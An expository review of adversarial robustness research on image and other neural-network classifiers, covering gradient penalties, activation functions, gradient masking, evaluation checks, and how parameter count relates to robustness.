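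Another way to control sensitivity is to cap the norm of each layer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation each became more robust as the cap fell, but that adversarial examples made for one network also worked more often on the others. Liang and Huang, by contrast, found that robust accuracy dropped when they shrank layer norms strongly. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's output and can undo a cap, so its removal may account for some of the difference.

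### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

These experiments used small images or small networks, and earlier attempts to make ImageNet classifiers robust by penalising their gradients had given poor or inconclusive results. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to the performance of adversarial training. They minimised

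0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Here L is the usual classification loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image, and ε is 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to rescale colour values before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the attacker's per-pixel limit after rescaling. The second term is 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an attacker can raise the loss within that limit.

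The penalty uses only the input gradient at the original image, so unlike adversarial training, it does not require attacked images. Minimising it requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, a procedure called double backpropagation. Each batch took 63% as long as a batch of adversarial training with three-step PGD.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied both methods to Swin-B, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image. Both runs started from publicly available pretrained weights. The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at three budgets, in per cent.

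| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The layout and parameter count are the same in every row. Penalizing the gradient on unaltered images was enough to raise robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 51.58%, about 92% of what adversarial training achieved. This is much better evidence than the LeNet experiment that gradient size matters, because the images are realistic and the attack is stronger.

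Adversarial training's lead over the penalty widens from 0.42 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.54 at 4/255. This is consistent with the penalty's use of a linear estimate, which becomes less accurate for larger perturbations. However, the adversarially trained network was trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one trained against smaller perturbations might have led by more at 1/255. A heavier penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.28%. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where a small residual network reached 39.60% at 8/255 with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training.

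The penalty acts on the same gradient that many attacks follow, so the gain might have come from gradient masking. Several checks suggest that it didn't. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalised network on adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network, and it classified 63.59% of them correctly. Its accuracy was only 54% under a PGD attack that used its own gradients. If those gradients had been uninformative, the transferred images would probably have fooled the network more often than the PGD attack did.

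### What the penalty changes besides the norm

The penalised network and the adversarially trained network had the same average Euclidean loss-gradient norm on clean images (0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network), but their robust accuracies at 4/255 differed by 4.5 percentage points. The average norm therefore does not determine robust accuracy, even when architecture and parameter count are fixed.

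Some of the remaining difference appears away from the original image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved step by step from clean images towards attacked ones and recorded the gradient at each step. The gradient grew in both networks, but faster in the penalised one, whose loss also became more curved a short distance from the image. They suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to the clean images, making its loss flat where the penalty was applied but less flat nearby.

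The penalty also reduced the loss's curvature at the clean images. A standard measure of the loss's second derivatives averaged about a million in the ordinary network, 0.79 in the penalised one and 0.75 in the adversarially trained one. The measure varied enormously from image to image, but the ordinary network's average was still far higher than the other two. The experiment shows that training for small gradients makes a network robust, but because slope and curvature changed together, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the smaller slope alone.

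The direction of the gradient also matters. In ordinary networks, the gradient tends to be large in flat areas of an image, while in robust ones it tends to be large along edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B with a loss term that favoured gradients matching a map of the image's edges. The term used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it did not directly constrain the norm. The network reached 35.02% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% accuracy on clean images. Training may have lowered the norm as a side effect, but a network can evidently become much more robust without a penalty on the norm.

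### The same penalty with a different activation function

Whether the penalty works depends on the network's activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted input. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU and SiLU have similar shapes without the corner. None of the three has any weights, so replacing one with another does not change the parameter count.

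Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. This reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each version, including the original ReLU network for consistency. They then trained copies of each version for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with each method. The results are per cent accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

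| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

GELU has an advantage over ReLU of 23 percentage points with the gradient penalty, but only about one point with adversarial training. Researchers who used only one of these methods would therefore reach very different conclusions about how much the activation function affects robustness, depending on which method they chose.

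The ReLU network failed because it could not learn under the penalty, as its clean accuracy of 16.94% shows, so its result is not evidence that small gradients fail to protect ReLU networks. Gradient descent works when a small change in the weights changes the training loss predictably. In a ReLU network, a small change can switch a unit on or off, which makes the input gradient, and therefore the penalty, jump. Even the smooth networks collapsed without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, which may be another reason why earlier gradient penalties did badly.

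Under adversarial training, a moderately smooth activation function can give better robustness than a smoother one. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained two sizes of residual network on CIFAR-10 using a family of activation functions whose largest second derivative, a measure of their sharpest bend, could be set directly. When they tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy rose until the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, then fell. The peak stayed in that range with three methods of adversarial training and on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset. SiLU and GELU, with largest second derivatives of 0.5 and about 0.8, bend more gently than the best functions in this family, while ReLU's corner is infinitely sharp.

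The evidence is limited to one training run per setting. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline on either side of the peak to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which they found was lowest in the same range. If they are right, an activation function can affect robustness partly by changing how well adversarial training generalises, and comparing input gradients might miss this effect.

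### Gradient norms in published networks

Many comparisons of architectures use networks that other researchers trained. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss gradient of six such networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. Swin-L is a larger version of Swin-B. The last two columns separate the images that a network still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack from those it misclassified.

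| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Mean ℓ1 norm | Mean norm, correct after PGD | Mean norm, wrong after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.35 | 0.00 | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 84.84 | 0.00 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 86.13 | 0.00 | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 63.99 | 34.96 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
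| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86 | 56.16 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53 | 59.56 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

Adversarially trained networks have gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Among the adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rises as the norm falls, but there are only three of them, and the effect of the norm cannot be separated from the effects of size and training. Swin-B has far more weights than ResNet-50, and Swin-L has more still. One research group trained both Swins, while a different group trained the ResNet-50 with its own recipe.

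The average norm also depends on how many images a network gets wrong, because the loss gradient is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 36% of images before any attack, compared with 23% for Swin-B, and this by itself raises its average norm.

After PGD, ResNet-50 classifies 39.98% of the images correctly and Swin-B 59.25%. To estimate the size of this effect, we can calculate what ResNet-50's overall average would be if it had Swin-B's average norms in the last two columns. It would be 0.3998 × 10.96 + 0.6002 × 75.90, or about 50. The actual averages are 57 for ResNet-50 and 37 for Swin-B, so roughly two thirds of the gap would remain even if their gradients were equally large on images with the same outcome. That part of the gap results from Swin-B's better robust accuracy, so it can't help explain that accuracy.

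Within each adversarially trained network, the gradient is seven to eleven times larger on images the network misclassifies after a PGD attack than on images it still classifies correctly. Architecture, size and training recipe are held constant. However, the network had already misclassified more than half of the first group before the attack, and the large gradients on those images are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change a correct answer. A cleaner comparison would use the margin gradient, or only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

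Among the ordinary networks, gradient norm does not help predict robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Swin-B's average norm is 62% larger than Swin-L's, yet both have zero robust accuracy, as does ResNet-50. Even the smallest of these three averages is more than 40 times the largest among the adversarially trained networks, so the budget is far larger than an attacker needs. Differences in vulnerability might appear at a much smaller budget.

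Ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, appears to separate the networks. It leaves ResNet-50 with 0.25% accuracy, Swin-L with 2.07% and Swin-B with 2.77%, so Swin-B, which has the largest average gradient, would be the most robust. But AutoAttack fools the networks on all the images that PGD did not. For ResNet-50, there are about 25 such images, and their average gradient norm is 0.030, a hundred thousand times smaller than the norm on the rest. PGD had almost no gradient to follow on these images, so its failure reflects a limitation of the attack rather than the network's robustness.

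*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) covers networks that predict physical quantities, such as the flow of a fluid, and so have no classes or decision boundaries. For one trained network, the correlation between the norm of the error's gradient at each clean input and the extra error that an attack caused fell from 0.900 at the smallest budget to 0.627 at a budget eight times as large. At the two largest budgets, the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures how far the network can stretch a small change in its input, predicted the extra error better than the gradient norm did. These correlations are all across inputs to a single network, so they do not show that the norm would rank different networks correctly.

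### Ranking networks by the pattern of their gradients

If the location of the gradient matters as well as its size, its spatial pattern might help to rank networks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a score called structural gradient alignment. They take the loss gradient at an image and keep only the sign of each entry, in some settings dropping the smallest entries. They then find the edges in the resulting map and in the image, and measure how well the two sets of edges match. The score makes little or no use of the gradient's magnitude.

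Wang and colleagues tested the score on 38 systems, including image classifiers and models that combine vision with language. For every pair of systems in a group, they checked whether the score ranked the two in the same order as robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. With ten images per system, the two rankings agreed for 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement fell to 62.1% when they shuffled the locations of the gradient's entries, which leaves its norm and all its other non-spatial statistics unchanged.

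The shuffling shows that the score depends heavily on spatial pattern. It does not show how well the norm would have ranked the same systems, because the score was not designed to use the norm. Wang and colleagues also tested the ratio of margin to gradient norm, which is a fairer comparison. On the two groups of ordinary image classifiers, the ratio was informative, but less so than structural gradient alignment. It ordered between 72% and 89% of pairs correctly, depending on the group and the images, compared with 87% to 97% for structural gradient alignment.

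The test conditions may have made the ratio perform worse. The images were photographs of faces and places from outside the classifiers' task, and each network's own prediction was used as the correct label. A margin means less when the image may not belong to any of the classes. The highest agreement for either method also came from a group that was unusually easy to rank. Twelve of its thirteen classifiers were residual networks adversarially trained with budgets ranging from 0.1 to 1.0, so a method could get most of the order right by detecting how strong the training had been.

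Wang and colleagues claim only that the score can rank systems that share a task, a type of perturbation and an attack. Their groups mix architectures, but the score works less well on some architectures than on others. A separate test compared networks only with others of the same architecture. The score ordered about 98% of pairs correctly among twelve ResNets, and between 78% and 89% for two vision transformers used as ordinary classifiers. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best settings for each architecture after seeing the results, and several architectures had only two or three networks.

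The gradients of vision transformers tend to be patchy and fragmented, while those of ResNets and Swins are more continuous. A transformer could therefore score lower than an equally robust ResNet because of how its gradients are laid out. Wang and colleagues warn that raw gradient magnitudes are not directly comparable across architectures either, because the scale of the logits, image preprocessing and the network's parameterisation can all rescale the gradient. Dividing the margin by its gradient norm cancels the scale of the logits, and measuring both against the original colour values removes differences in preprocessing.

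## When does a small gradient only make a network look robust?

Gradient masking can make one architecture look more robust than another. One cause is higher confidence, which shrinks the loss gradient even if an attacker can still alter the network's answer with an input change of the same size.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

For a two-class network, cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the logistic loss of the earlier toy network. Its gradient is the margin gradient h multiplied by 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the probability of the correct class and m is the margin:

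norm of the loss gradient = (1 − p)‖h‖₁ = ‖h‖₁ / (1 + exp(m))

Take the earlier image with a margin of 2 and a margin-gradient norm of 400, and multiply both logits by 10.

| | Original network | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 20 |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 400 | 4,000 |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 − p | 0.119 | 0.000000002 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | 48 | 0.000008 |

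The loss gradient is now almost six million times smaller. But the two networks classify every possible image the same way, so they are equally robust.

### How rounding stops the attack

Under a per-pixel limit, PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. With exact arithmetic, it would take the same steps on both networks, even though one has a tiny gradient. But people usually train and attack networks with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits.

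32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. In the rescaled network, p is closer to 1 than that, so the computer rounds it to 1. Some two-class networks have a single output that gives the probability of one class. If that class is correct, the loss gradient is p − 1 times the gradient of the output, so rounding p to 1 makes the loss gradient exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of this gradient to change the image, so it leaves the image as it is. Starting from a random point within the budget helps only if the gradient is non-zero there.

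A network with a separate logit for each class is a little harder to silence. Its loss gradient is

(p − 1) × (gradient of the correct logit) + q × (gradient of the other logit)

where q is the probability of the other class. Rounding p to 1 removes the first term, but q is about 0.000000002, which a 32-bit number can store without difficulty. PGD therefore still raises the wrong logit but no longer tries to lower the correct one, which may be a poor direction. The gradient becomes exactly zero only when q is too small to store. This takes a margin of roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the very smallest numbers.

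Croce and Hein (2020) showed the effect in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They examined a published CIFAR-10 network that was supposed to be robust. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial examples. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack found far more.

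Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how common the problem is by attacking 30 published robust networks. One, a ResNet-18 with 81.30% clean accuracy, scored 79.12% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.12% when they rescaled the logits before each step. Rescaling lowered the robust accuracy of the other 29 networks by less than four percentage points. Masking as severe as the ResNet-18's therefore seems rare among published defences, but even an error of two or three points could reverse the ranking of two architectures with similar scores.

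An architecture that tends to produce large logits can falsely appear robust in this way. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. How large they grow may depend on the architecture, network size, length of training and regularisation. Two architectures could have the same minimum adversarial perturbation size and still get very different scores under PGD.

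### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

An attacker need not use the loss that the network was trained on. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves it unchanged. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR.

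Another solution is to keep cross-entropy but first multiply the logits by t/m, so that the margin is always t. Yu and colleagues choose the t that makes the computed gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With two classes, their formula reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives t ≈ 1.28. The norm of the loss gradient is then about 0.28 × ‖h‖₁/m, or 56 for both networks in the example. Because ‖h‖₁/m is the reciprocal of the straight-line estimate of the smallest successful perturbation, the gradient is large exactly when that estimate is small.

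### Ballot classifiers with no defence

Researchers have mostly encountered gradient masking in networks with an added defence, but Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found it in ordinary networks. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a United States paper ballot was marked or blank from 40×50-pixel greyscale images. The smallest classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 weights, and the largest were two vision transformers, Twins and CaiT, with about 56 million each. They used one training set with only clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and another that added more than 400,000 artificial marks close to the border between the two classes.

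Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on three of the classifiers, using 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, and recorded when the gradient was exactly zero. After training on the clear bubbles, a ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000 images. SimpleCNN, which has three convolutional layers, had a zero gradient on all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. The SVM never had a zero gradient. After training on the larger set, the count fell from 1,000 to 179 for ResNet-20 and from 500 to 498 for SimpleCNN.

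They traced the zero gradients to the last layer. For one artificial mark, ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and the computed probability of the wrong class was zero. For a similar-looking mark with a gap of 36.6, the gradient was not zero.

DLR needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, making their loss minus the margin. This loss is not scale-invariant, but its gradient has no factor 1 − p, so confident outputs do not make the gradient vanish. The table gives robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, in per cent, for networks trained on the larger set.

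| Network | Cross-entropy, 16/255 | Modified loss, 16/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Modified loss, 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 64.7 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| CaiT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 16/255, ResNet-20 is the most robust of the six networks under cross-entropy and ties for last under the modified loss. The networks and images are the same, and only the attacker's loss has changed. A researcher who used cross-entropy alone might have credited the residual design with an advantage that did not exist. (A score of 50% here means that the attack made the network read every blank bubble as marked but could not make it read a marked bubble as blank.)

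Zero gradients do not rule out real robustness. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had a zero gradient at every image tested, yet at 16/255 it kept 100% accuracy under cross-entropy and 99.5% under the modified loss. The two scores differed widely only at larger budgets, such as 64/255, where accuracy was 100% under cross-entropy and 50% under the modified loss. Clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles are far apart, so a network trained only on them can have a decision boundary far from both.

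### Learned activation curves and misleading slopes

A large gradient can also mislead an attack. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) replace fixed activation functions with learned curves, one on each connection. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KAN) for Time Series Classification and Robust Analysis* (Dong, Zheng and Chen, 2024) tests a version in which each curve is the sum of a fixed SiLU function and a spline, which is a chain of short polynomial pieces. The grid size sets the number of pieces, so a larger grid allows a more jagged curve.

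Dong and colleagues trained KANs on 128 time-series datasets, such as medical and sensor recordings. Networks with a grid size of 50 generally had larger Lipschitz constants than networks with a grid size of 1, so they should have been easier to attack. But on 104 of the 128 datasets, PGD's success rate was no higher against the larger-grid networks.

As a preliminary explanation, they suggest that the spline contributes little to a network's output but much of its gradient. PGD would then follow the spline's steep local slopes, while the smoother SiLU part decided the class. A one-dimensional function shows how this could happen. Suppose the margin at input x is

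m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Over any sizeable distance the margin rises by about 1 per unit, so an attacker should move left to lower it. The sine term never changes the margin by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope vary between −9 and 11 instead of staying at 1. The slope is negative at about 47% of points, where an attacker following it would move right. An attack that follows the slope in small steps will soon get stuck in a local minimum created by the sine term.

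The attack that Dong and colleagues used would be especially vulnerable to this. It took 100 steps, each 1% of the budget, so a value in the series could reach the edge of its permitted range only if its gradient had the same sign at every step. If the sign kept changing, the steps would partly cancel. By comparison, the most effective fixed step size in Croce and Hein's tests was usually a quarter of the budget.

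An attack that does not depend on the spline's slopes would distinguish misdirection from real robustness. Researchers could run a gradient-free attack on both grid sizes, or run PGD with the gradient of the SiLU part alone while still checking the full network's answers. If the grid-50 networks then lost their advantage, PGD had been misdirected. If they remained harder to attack under every method, the case for real robustness would be much stronger, and the larger Lipschitz constants might describe regions far from the data. Dong and colleagues ran only PGD, so their results fit either explanation. Median clean accuracy also differed, at 79.9% for a grid size of 1 and 69.8% for a grid size of 50.

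### Shallow networks for intrusion detection

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) is the largest of these studies by number of experiments. It covers software that inspects network traffic for attacks, in about 2,200 configurations with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, and three activation functions. The attack success rate rose with depth and was much lower with ReLU than with the smoother tanh and ELU. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that a shallow ReLU network with about 30 features needs no further defence.

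They did not test this conclusion with gradient-free attacks or report attacks transferred from other networks. All three of their attacks (the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD) follow the loss gradient. The paper's title does limit the claim to gradient-based attacks.

The limitation matters most for the activation functions, because elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a slope of zero, so the gradient doesn't show what would happen if a larger change switched the unit on. They also argue that real intruders do not compute gradients and would more plausibly make blind changes. If gradient masking does explain ReLU's advantage, there is no reason to expect the advantage to hold against those intruders.

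The result for depth is harder to dismiss. The shallowest network's confidence in the correct class fell considerably under attack, so its gradients must have been of some use to the attacks. The deep networks more often gave very confident outputs, and any masking this caused would have made them look more robust, not less. A gradient-free test might therefore confirm the trend. But the deeper networks were also larger, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size.

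elShehaby and Matrawy also compared their preferred network with deeper ones that had received adversarial training. At the largest budget, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the shallow network and more than 50% of the time against the deep ReLU networks. But the shallow network had 30 input features and the deep ones had 123. By the square-root rule for input dimension, that difference alone would roughly double the gradient norm at initialisation.

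### What the diagnostic checks can detect

Running PGD for more steps is the easiest check, but a weak one. If the gradient is zero, a thousand steps achieve no more than one. Croce and Hein found that even when the gradient is usable, PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations. An unchanged score therefore shows only that this attack has reached its limit. Changing the step size, the starting point or the loss is more informative.

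Raising the budget can prove that an attack has failed. At 255/255, the attacker may replace the image with any other, including one from a different class, so a working attack should reduce robust accuracy to zero. ResNet-20 scored 64.4% on the ballots at that budget, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples. Robust accuracy also cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is allowed under a larger one, yet ResNet-20's measured score under cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255.

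Passing the budget check proves much less. VGG-16's score under cross-entropy fell to zero at 64/255 but then rose to 45.3% at 255/255, so a researcher who stopped at 64/255 would have noticed nothing wrong. Failing the check also doesn't show that every score is inflated, since VGG-16's scores up to 64/255 were almost the same under both losses.

Scale-invariant losses correct for large logits but not for a jagged loss surface, and they are sometimes weaker than cross-entropy. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, another ResNet-18 scored 45.75% under cross-entropy, 46.89% under DLR and 43.57% with rescaled logits. A different network scored 47.05% with rescaled logits but 39.76% under the full AutoAttack, so rescaling had missed many adversarial examples. It is safer to run attacks with several losses and count an image as robust only if none of them succeeds.

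A gradient-free attack avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs. Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help. If it succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading. But random search over 150,528 colour values is inefficient, so its failure is little evidence of robustness. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested DeiT-S with a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. At 4/255, accuracy was 66.14% under Square Attack but zero under a version of PGD that replaced the compression step's unusable gradient with a simple approximation.

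In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples using one network and tries them on another. If the transferred examples fool a network more often than examples made with its own gradients, its gradients are probably masked. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used this reasoning to defend their gradient penalty. The reverse result is less informative, because examples may fail to transfer when the two networks respond to different features. This is a particular problem when comparing architectures, since examples made on a convolutional network may transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, which would make the transformers look more robust.

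Researchers can also test the gradient itself. Guesmi and Shafique moved images a very short distance in random directions and compared the measured change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicted. A mismatch would reveal that the software had computed the gradient wrongly. However, a completely flat loss would pass, because the predicted and measured changes would both be zero, so Guesmi and Shafique also reported the size of the gradient. The function m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) would pass too, because its slope predicts the change in the margin almost perfectly over a distance of 0.0001. The prediction fails only over longer distances, such as 0.1, so the check has to include steps as large as the attacker's budget.

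## How much of the difference between architectures does parameter count explain?

A network's parameter count is easier to study than its gradients, because researchers set it before training and gradient masking cannot distort it. Within a family of networks, adding parameters usually raises robustness, with diminishing returns. Across families, parameter count predicts little about robustness, and networks with the same count can differ by almost 20 percentage points in average robust accuracy.

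### A limit on how smooth a small network can be

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem, called the law of robustness, that links a network's size to its Lipschitz constant. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples with d input values each, then, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The network fits the training labels more closely than their noise level allows without memorising some of the noise. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) stresses this condition.
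- The network's output varies smoothly with its weights, and the weights stay below a polynomial bound. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) notes that the bound is indispensable for networks of depth three.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs when d is large.

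The proof is essentially a counting argument. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d from one input to another. A single such function, chosen without seeing the labels, therefore matches the noise in n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p bounded weights can produce roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, which says that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

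CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 11 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √(154/11) ≈ 3.7, up to constants, and quadrupling the size to 44 million halves the minimum to 1.9. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values each, the minimum is about 88 for ResNet-50 and 47 for ViT-B. These figures assume images rescaled to a length of about 1, so they are not comparable with the gradient norms in earlier sections.

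The law limits how smooth a small network can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Trained networks can be far less smooth than the law allows. For example, adversarial training made Swin-B's gradients about a hundred times smaller without changing its parameter count. The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* relaxes some of the conditions. It proves, up to a logarithmic factor, that a two-layer network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), however large its weights are. The result covers ReLU and other continuous piecewise-linear activations, and it matches the general law because such a network has about md parameters. The paper also constructs a network with 2n neurons that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a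 Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n grows. The minimum is therefore attainable in that setting, but training may not find such a network.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers. It bounds the average confidence of the predictions divided by their Lipschitz constant, a quantity related to the margin-to-gradient ratio. If a classifier fits its training labels with error below the noise level, this quantity is at most of order √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. A high value therefore requires about nd parameters, or 193 billion for ImageNet.

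The isoperimetry assumption is harder to drop. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists bounds that hold for any distribution with bounded support, one of which has order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, so the bound places almost no limit on a network of any size.

### Why a larger network can also be steeper

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derived a bound that points the other way. For a plain network with random Gaussian weights, they showed that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of

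(√h_in + √h_out) × σ

where h_in and h_out are the widths before and after the layer and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. Widening the layers raises this bound, and adding layers usually does too. There is no contradiction with Bubeck and Sellke, whose lower bound falls as networks grow. The true constant lies somewhere between the two, and neither bound determines whether it rises or falls.

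The effect of width also depends on keeping σ fixed. Under He initialisation, σ is √(2/h_in), so each layer of constant width contributes a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8, whatever its width. The bound then mainly reflects depth, as the product of layer norms does. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* compares a product bound with a lower bound, based on the largest Jacobian norm found among inputs, for networks of various sizes. The lower bound matched the robust accuracy results well.

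The experiments by Huang, Wang and colleagues are better evidence than their bound. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 46 million parameters and three stages of five blocks, with two convolutional layers per block. The image grid shrinks from 32×32 to 16×16 to 8×8 across the stages, while the number of channels (separate feature maps) doubles. They trained every network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD at the same budget. In one experiment, they reduced only the width of the last stage.

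| Width factor of last stage | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (standard) | 46.16 | 87.13 | 52.04 |
| 8 | 33.80 | 87.17 | 52.62 |
| 6 | 24.10 | 86.80 | 53.57 |
| 4 | 17.05 | 87.03 | 54.28 |
| 2 | 12.66 | 86.79 | 53.95 |

The network with 17 million parameters had 2.2 percentage points higher robust accuracy than the one with 46 million, and clean accuracy barely changed. Narrowing the first or second stage instead made the network less robust, until the width factor reached 4. Removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by about two points relative to the standard network.

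They also trained all 125 networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of the three stages. Robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks with roughly 20 million parameters, and some of these were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The standard design ranked 45th for robust accuracy. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and reached 54.03% robust accuracy with 22 million parameters.

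Larger models were still more robust when their proportions were kept fixed. Scaled versions of the width-factor-4 design reached robust accuracies of 50.90% with 1.07 million parameters, 54.07% with 4.27 million, 54.99% with 17 million and 55.35% with 68 million. The first fourfold increase added about three points, and the last added less than half a point. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the same 17-million-parameter design scored 54.28% in one table and 54.99% in the other.

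Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether smoothness explained the result by measuring how much the logits changed between each test image and its PGD version, relative to the change in the image. This ratio is an empirical Lipschitz constant. As they shrank the last stage, the ratio fell and PGD changed the predicted class of a smaller share of images. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the ratio but did not improve robustness. A smaller network can be smoother without being more robust, because it loses capacity that adversarial training needs.

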